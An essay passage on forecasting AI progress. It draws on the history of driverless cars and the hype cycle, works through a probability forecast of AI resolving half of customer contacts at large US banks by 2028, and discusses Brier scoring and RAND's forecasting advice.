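The $50 billion forecast gave Cruise a reason to expand fast, but the lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. The accident also involved the kind of rare event that makes driving hard to automate. The damage was mostly limited to Cruise. California let Waymo keep operating, and Waymo's paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 100,000 a week in August 2024.

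### Driverless services in late 2026

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 4,000 (October) | over 1,300 (December) |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week to October) |
| Total miles | 271 million driverless (to June) | over 10 million "autonomous" (December) |
| Location | 15 American cities | mostly Texas and Florida |

The weekly figures come from Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla didn't say whether its total includes supervised driving. Other companies also run large services. Baidu, in China, reported a peak of more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025.

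Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, and in September 2026 it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone. Its cars still drive only 3.9 million miles a week, or roughly one of every 16,000 miles that Americans travel by road. Waymo now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. It had hoped to reach that number within a few years of 2018.

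Mapping no longer seems to be the main limit on Waymo's growth. In late October the company announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities within about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Money may be a bigger problem. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's cars had no passenger for 48% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

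By one estimate, companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving by 2022, and much of that money went to companies that later closed. Investors who had correctly forecast a loss-making service in 15 cities by 2026 would have put in far less, which is one reason to doubt that driverless taxis would exist without the early enthusiasm. Overoptimism wasted a great deal of money on driverless cars, but it probably made them arrive sooner.

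### The hype cycle

Many people expect disappointment with a new technology to be temporary because of the *hype cycle*, a curve that Gartner has published since 1995. On this curve, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" after a breakthrough, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" after early failures, and then rise slowly to a "plateau of productivity" as users learn what the technology is good for.

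In 2010 Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer pointed out that Gartner's hype cycle curve combines two different things, the rise and fall of enthusiasm and the slow improvement of the technology itself. Nobody can measure a technology's position on the curve, so Gartner's analysts decide where to put it. Steinert and Leifer also followed technologies through successive charts and found that many did not move along the curve as the model predicts.

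The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts from 2000 to 2016, which covered more than 200 emerging technologies. He thought only about four, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had followed the cycle reasonably well. More than 50 appeared in a single year and then vanished from the charts. In 2024, *The Economist* estimated that a larger share, perhaps a fifth, go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover. If both of its estimates are right, about half of technologies reach that stage.

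Disappointment therefore does not predict later success. Of the four cases, only driverless cars come close to following Gartner's curve. In October 2022, the month that Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI, *Bloomberg Businessweek* ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". Less than two years later, Waymo reached 100,000 rides a week. Watson for Oncology never recovered, and British AI research regained its funding because the government feared Japanese competition.

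Share prices don't follow a regular pattern either. Wang and Chen cite a 2019 study by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, who examined 40 cases in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled within two years. The shares then crashed in about half of these cases, but average returns over all 40 were not unusually low.

Gartner's numerical forecasts are more useful than its curve because people can check them. Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expect to within two years. It also predicts that organisations will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

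### How today's boom differs

Spending and sales are both much higher in today's boom than in the one in the 1980s, and customers can try a chatbot without a long hospital project like the one Watson needed. In 1973 Michie could show visitors a robot, but he had no measure like METR's time horizons to show that machines were improving steadily.

These differences make a collapse like that of 1973 or 1987 less likely, but reliable general systems could still take a long time to arrive. Driverless cars did, despite rich backers and rapid early progress. Sceptics can also read too much into past failures. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* criticised researchers for assuming that past trends would continue, but AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected.

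The pressure on companies to promise general-purpose AI has hardly changed. Sarma and colleagues note that leaders of AI companies are among the forecasters who put AGI only one to four years away. A company that promises to automate most work can justify a much higher valuation than one that promises to process insurance claims, just as a self-driving car that could handle every road sounded more valuable than a driverless taxi service in Phoenix.

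In 1973 a single funding council could end most of a country's AI research. Today many investors and several governments fund that research, so no single report could end most of it, but investors could still lose confidence at the same time. If they did, customers could keep using the models that already work, as Digital kept using XCON after the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

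## How should one forecast when claims, spending and use disagree?

A forecaster can split a question into parts and use each kind of evidence only for the part it bears on. Test scores help with when AI will be reliable enough for a job, adoption surveys with how quickly firms will then use it, and investment with whether developers can keep paying for better models. One workable procedure has eight steps:

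1. Fix the quantity and name who will measure it.
2. Find out how much AI does now.
3. State the reliability the job needs.
4. Estimate when AI systems will reach it.
5. Add a range of possible delays before deployment.
6. Discount sources that gain from a particular answer.
7. Split the forecast on whether funding continues.
8. Write down what would change the forecast.

The illustrative probabilities used below imply about a 19% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will resolve without human help at least half of customer-service contacts at large US banks.

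### Defining the question

The forecast pools contacts from the last three months of 2028 across "large US banks", meaning the ten with the most domestic deposits. A contact is a customer's request, by phone, chat or message, for the bank to explain, change or correct something. Looking up a balance doesn't count. AI resolves a contact if no employee or contractor takes part and the customer doesn't come back about the same problem within 14 days.

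Repeated calls about one problem count as a single contact. This rule matters more now that customers can have AI call for them. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes a bot that phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers. If such bots called a bank thousands of times a day and the bank's own AI answered, AI's share of calls would rise sharply without reducing the number of calls employees handle.

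Banks don't publish this figure, so somebody has to measure it. An accounting firm, chosen before anyone makes a forecast, could check 2,000 randomly selected contacts from the ten banks, which would give the share to within about two percentage points. The question also needs a rule for banks that refuse to take part. The simplest is to cancel the question if fewer than seven agree, though the forecasts then couldn't be scored.

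### How much AI resolves today

Bank of America's figures can support almost any starting point for a forecast. The bank counts nearly 200 million interactions a quarter with Erica, its AI assistant. In Fox Business' *Bank of America CEO*, chief executive Brian Moynihan says each interaction would otherwise have been a phone call, a branch visit or something similar. More than 18,000 customer service representatives use a related tool for help during calls, according to Bank of America (2026). If each representative takes 40 calls a day, they handle about 45 million a quarter, and AI already handles 82% of calls and Erica interactions combined.

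The bank's technology chief gave a different measure, telling American Banker in *'Revenue opportunities everywhere'* that Erica does the work of 11,000 people every day. Combined with the work of 18,000 representatives, Erica's share would be 38% of the total.

These two claims don't fit together well. When Moynihan spoke, Erica had at least 150 million interactions a quarter. To handle that many, 11,000 people would each have to take about 150 calls a day, or one every three minutes. Many of the interactions were probably much smaller than an ordinary service call. If only one in 20 of today's interactions replaces a real contact, AI's share is about 18%.

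The bank also said that more than 98% of Erica's users find the information they need (Bank of America, 2025). But a customer can find the page about disputed charges without getting the dispute resolved. For the question as defined here, about 20% seems a reasonable starting point, though it is only a guess.

### The reliability the job needs

Suppose a bank lets AI attempt 60% of customer contacts and sends the rest straight to employees. To resolve half of all contacts, the AI must resolve 50/60, or 83%, of those it attempts. It must also make serious mistakes no more often than employees do, so it has to hand over the contacts it is likely to get wrong. Passing a customer to an employee takes a few minutes, whereas closing the wrong account could lead to a lawsuit.

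A test built for this kind of work is more useful here than METR's time horizon, because customer service contacts are short and their difficulty comes from the rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers of a fictional bank with requests such as replacing a card or disputing a payment. An AI agent had to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and take the right actions, and it passed only if the bank's database ended up exactly right. The average task needed about 19 documents and nearly ten actions.

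The best system passed 25.5% of tasks on a single try, and no system passed more than 13.4% on all four tries. Even when the agents received exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Some agents believed customers who falsely said that the bank had approved their disputes. Others asked for a higher credit limit while a dispute was pending, which the bank's rules forbade.

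Scores have since risen quickly. Barres, one of the test's developers, put the best score at 37.4% in May. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard now shows a best score of 51.3%, with models from three developers within a point of each other. The odds of passing a typical task, s/(1 − s), have roughly tripled in the nine months since March. If they keep tripling every nine months, the best score will be about 76% in September 2027 and 91% in mid-2028.

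Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Most real customer contacts are simpler than these tasks, so banks may not need to wait for a score of 91%. But real customers are vaguer than simulated ones, and many of them phone. If funding continues, a 70% chance that systems will reach the required reliability by the end of 2028 seems defensible.

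### The deployment lag

Banks appear willing to pay for AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 customer service leaders in various industries and found that AI spending had risen 38% while overall service budgets had risen 2%. If AI started at 10% of the budget, spending on everything else must have fallen by about 2%.

Plans are less reliable than budgets, however. In autumn 2025, over 80% of service organisations expected to reduce their number of human agents, but only 20% of leaders had done so because of AI, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025). Executives were pressing 91% of leaders to adopt AI, so some of the plans may reflect that pressure more than any working system. By spring 2026, 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs, and 63% were letting staff numbers fall as people left (Gartner, 2026).

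Staff numbers are also an imperfect guide to how much of the work AI does. If a bank's customer contacts grow from 100 to 150 and AI resolves the extra 50, the bank still needs all its employees, even though AI now handles a third of the contacts. More than half of the leaders in Gartner's 2025 survey similarly reported stable staffing with more customers to serve.

Customers can slow deployment too. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found that 87% think companies using generative AI for service must offer a way to reach a person. Suppose AI could resolve 80% of a bank's customer contacts. If customers ask for a person in 30% of those cases, AI resolves 56% of all contacts. If they ask in 40%, it resolves 48% and the answer to the question is no.

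Banks are cautious about AI agents. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) refers to pilots, which may cover only a few employees. Four of the biggest American banks now turn away outside AI agents that try to log in as customers, and big banks won't let them move money on their own (PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026)). The fastest precedent is Klarna, whose assistant took two thirds of customer chats in its first month, but Klarna is a young company and those were only chats.

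The forecaster needs a range of lags, not a single date. Suppose that AI does become reliable enough by the end of 2028:

| When AI becomes reliable enough | Chance | Time left | Chance that banks finish in that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 0.5 | 18 months | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| End of 2027 | 0.3 | 12 months | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mid-2028 | 0.2 | 6 months | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.30 |

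The chance that deployment follows in time is therefore 0.3.

### Combining the probabilities

The last input is the probability that investors keep funding AI at roughly the current rate, assumed here to be 0.7. If funding contracts, the chance of reaching the required reliability falls only from 0.7 to 0.5, because existing models still work and developers can still improve their methods.

| Funding | Chance | AI reliable enough in time | Banks deploy it in time | Product |
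|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.147 |
| Contracts | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Total | | | | 0.192 |

The overall chance that AI becomes reliable enough is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.64. Multiplying by 0.3 gives about 0.19. All of these inputs are judgements, so it is worth checking how much each one matters:

| Input | Value used | Forecast if the input is 0.2 lower | Forecast if it is 0.2 higher |
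|---|---|---|---|
| Funding continues | 0.7 | 18% | 20% |
| Reliable enough, if funding continues | 0.7 | 15% | 23% |
| Reliable enough, if funding contracts | 0.5 | 17% | 21% |
| Banks deploy in time | 0.3 | 6% | 32% |

Deployment matters most by far. A forecaster with a spare week would do better to interview people who run bank call centres than to study chip orders. Funding barely matters for this question, though it would matter more for one about 2035.

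Reliability matters more than the table shows, because the date when AI becomes reliable determines how long banks have to deploy it. If every date in the lag table were six months later, the chance of timely deployment would fall from 0.30 to about 0.12, and the forecast would fall from 19% to 7%.

### What would change the forecast

Suppose the accounting firm runs a trial audit at the end of 2027. If AI already resolves at least 30% of contacts, the forecaster might raise reliability to 0.9 and deployment to 0.5, which would give a forecast of 45%. If the share is below 30%, the forecast might drop to 6%.

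Writing these numbers down in advance also helps check today's forecast, which should equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. For 45% and 6% to average 19%, the chance of a good audit result must be about one in three. Someone who thinks it is closer to one in ten should either lower today's forecast or revise the later ones.

### Two opposite mistakes

Some forecasters infer deployment directly from capability. They see a score of 51% on a banking test, or a famous mathematical problem solved with AI, and conclude that AI will soon run the call centre. In the example, a forecaster who did this would leave out the last step and answer 64% instead of 19%.

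Others infer from slow deployment that AI can't do the work. Suppose that 2028 ends with AI resolving only a fifth of contacts. On the numbers above, this would happen fairly often even with reliable systems. Missing the 50% mark should lower the forecaster's belief that AI became reliable enough from 64% to

0.64 × 0.7 / (0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 1) = 55%

which is a small change. (A share as low as a fifth might justify a somewhat larger one.) The banks' refusal to let customers' AI agents move money is even weaker evidence, since a bank would worry about fraud and liability however capable the agents were.

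The first mistake is tempting for people who follow AI research and the second for people who work in large organisations.

### Why long chains of steps come out too low

Splitting a forecast into steps can introduce its own bias. Suppose a forecaster lists five things that must happen at the banks: regulators accept the system, lawyers settle who is liable, engineers connect the old databases, customers tolerate it, and managers reorganise the work. If each seems 70% likely, multiplying the probabilities gives only a 17% chance that all five happen.

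But these steps are related. If half of all possible futures are easy ones, in which each step has a 95% chance, and half are hard ones, in which each has a 45% chance, then each step still has a 70% chance overall. The chance of all five is now

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵ = 40%

or more than twice as high.

On the banking test, for example, the system passed 24.7% of tasks on a single try in the set-up with the best score over four tries. If the tries were independent, it would pass all four on 0.247⁴ of tasks, or 0.4%. It actually did so on 13.4%, because a system that can do a task once can often do it again.

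Multiplication is still correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. In the example with easy and hard futures, the second step has a 79% chance once the first has succeeded, and the third has an 86% chance once both have. People tend to forget this adjustment and write 70% each time. They also leave out other routes to the same result. The bank forecast assumes that firms never deploy AI until it is reliable enough, although some have deployed it too early in the past. If there were a 5% chance of early deployment in the futures where AI falls short, the forecast would rise by nearly two percentage points.

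It helps to keep the chain of steps short and to compare the result with a direct guess. If the two differ a lot, one of them is missing something. The bias can also run the other way, for instance when a forecaster forgets a step that could fail and so estimates too high a probability.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to score probabilities is the *Brier score*:

B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

For each of n questions, p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25.

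Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence make a convenient example. She listed five things that AI probably would be able to do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and making a coherent four-minute video. She was about 80% sure of each and expected to get four right. If she does, her score on the five is

(4 × 0.2² + 0.8²)/5 = 0.16

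| Probability given to all five | Score if four happen | Score if all five happen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.00 |

A forecaster who is 80% sure gets the best score on average by saying 80%. Forecasters who state higher probabilities score better if every predicted event happens, but worse on any that doesn't.

One question can't show who forecasts well, because someone can reason worse and still score much better. If AI does resolve half of bank contacts by the end of 2028, a forecaster who said 19% scores 0.66, and one who said 64% because they forgot about deployment scores 0.13, where lower is better.

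Telling a forecaster's skill from luck takes many questions. Suppose events happen 80% of the time, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.04 per question on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.16. It takes about 64 unrelated questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Questions about AI are often related, so more are needed.

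Short-range questions are necessary because nobody can wait for 64 questions about 2050 to resolve. Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. They cite a tournament that American intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015, which identified people and methods that did much better than the baselines. For the banks, suitable questions might be whether the top score on the banking test will pass 75% by September 2027, or whether any large bank will let its own AI refund a disputed charge without approval by the end of 2027. The answers would also help update the main forecast.

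Short-range questions also let forecasters learn. Todd says that he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Sarma and colleagues report that machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's contest were better calibrated by the second year, but that superforecasters still guessed too low.

Forecasters should keep separate scores for their predictions about capability, deployment and economic effects. In 2025 Cotra overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue, and a single average would hide both errors. A forecaster with a good record on benchmarks deserves weight on questions about reliability, but not necessarily on how quickly a bank will reorganise its call centre.

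### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to answer *conditional* questions, such as how progress would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. They argue that officials learn little from a bare 20% chance about whether their actions would change it. This is good advice. A bank executive would learn more than "19%" conveys from two forecasts, one for banks that start connecting their records to AI now and one for banks that wait until 2028.

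However, conditional forecasts can't be scored if the condition never occurs, and they don't necessarily reveal cause and effect. For example, funding might contract *because* AI had disappointed, in which case AI would do worse in those futures even if the lost money made no difference.

RAND's second recommendation is to set observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But the same study warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. It notes that policy has not changed much even though AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and that people argue about what a threshold means even as AI crosses it.

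The two passages are compatible if a trigger commits people only to reconsider. But officials can easily ignore such a weak commitment. A better version would name who must reconsider, set a deadline, and record in advance how far the forecast should move, as in the audit example. The trigger also has to be measurable, and "half of AI research" probably isn't, for much the same reasons that "90% of code" wasn't.

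The strongest recommendation is independent checking of benchmarks and of the models that forecasters use. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, and that the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta entered a specially tuned model in a public ranking, and that model differed substantially from the version it released.

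Even honest tests need checking for errors. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for an airline customer-service test, a predecessor of the banking test, lists known problems in 24 of the airline test's 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys. Two reviewers who hadn't written the banking tasks checked every one of them, which is a good reason to trust the banking test's scores more.

RAND rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals and forecasts of economic impact as weak ones, based on their consistency and independence, not their accuracy. For the bank question, the robust signals bear mostly on funding and reliability, but the most important input is how fast banks deploy AI. Sarma and colleagues call for better data on adoption and for models of what holds it back in each sector. For questions like this one, that work deserves funding before another model of when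 AGI will arrive.
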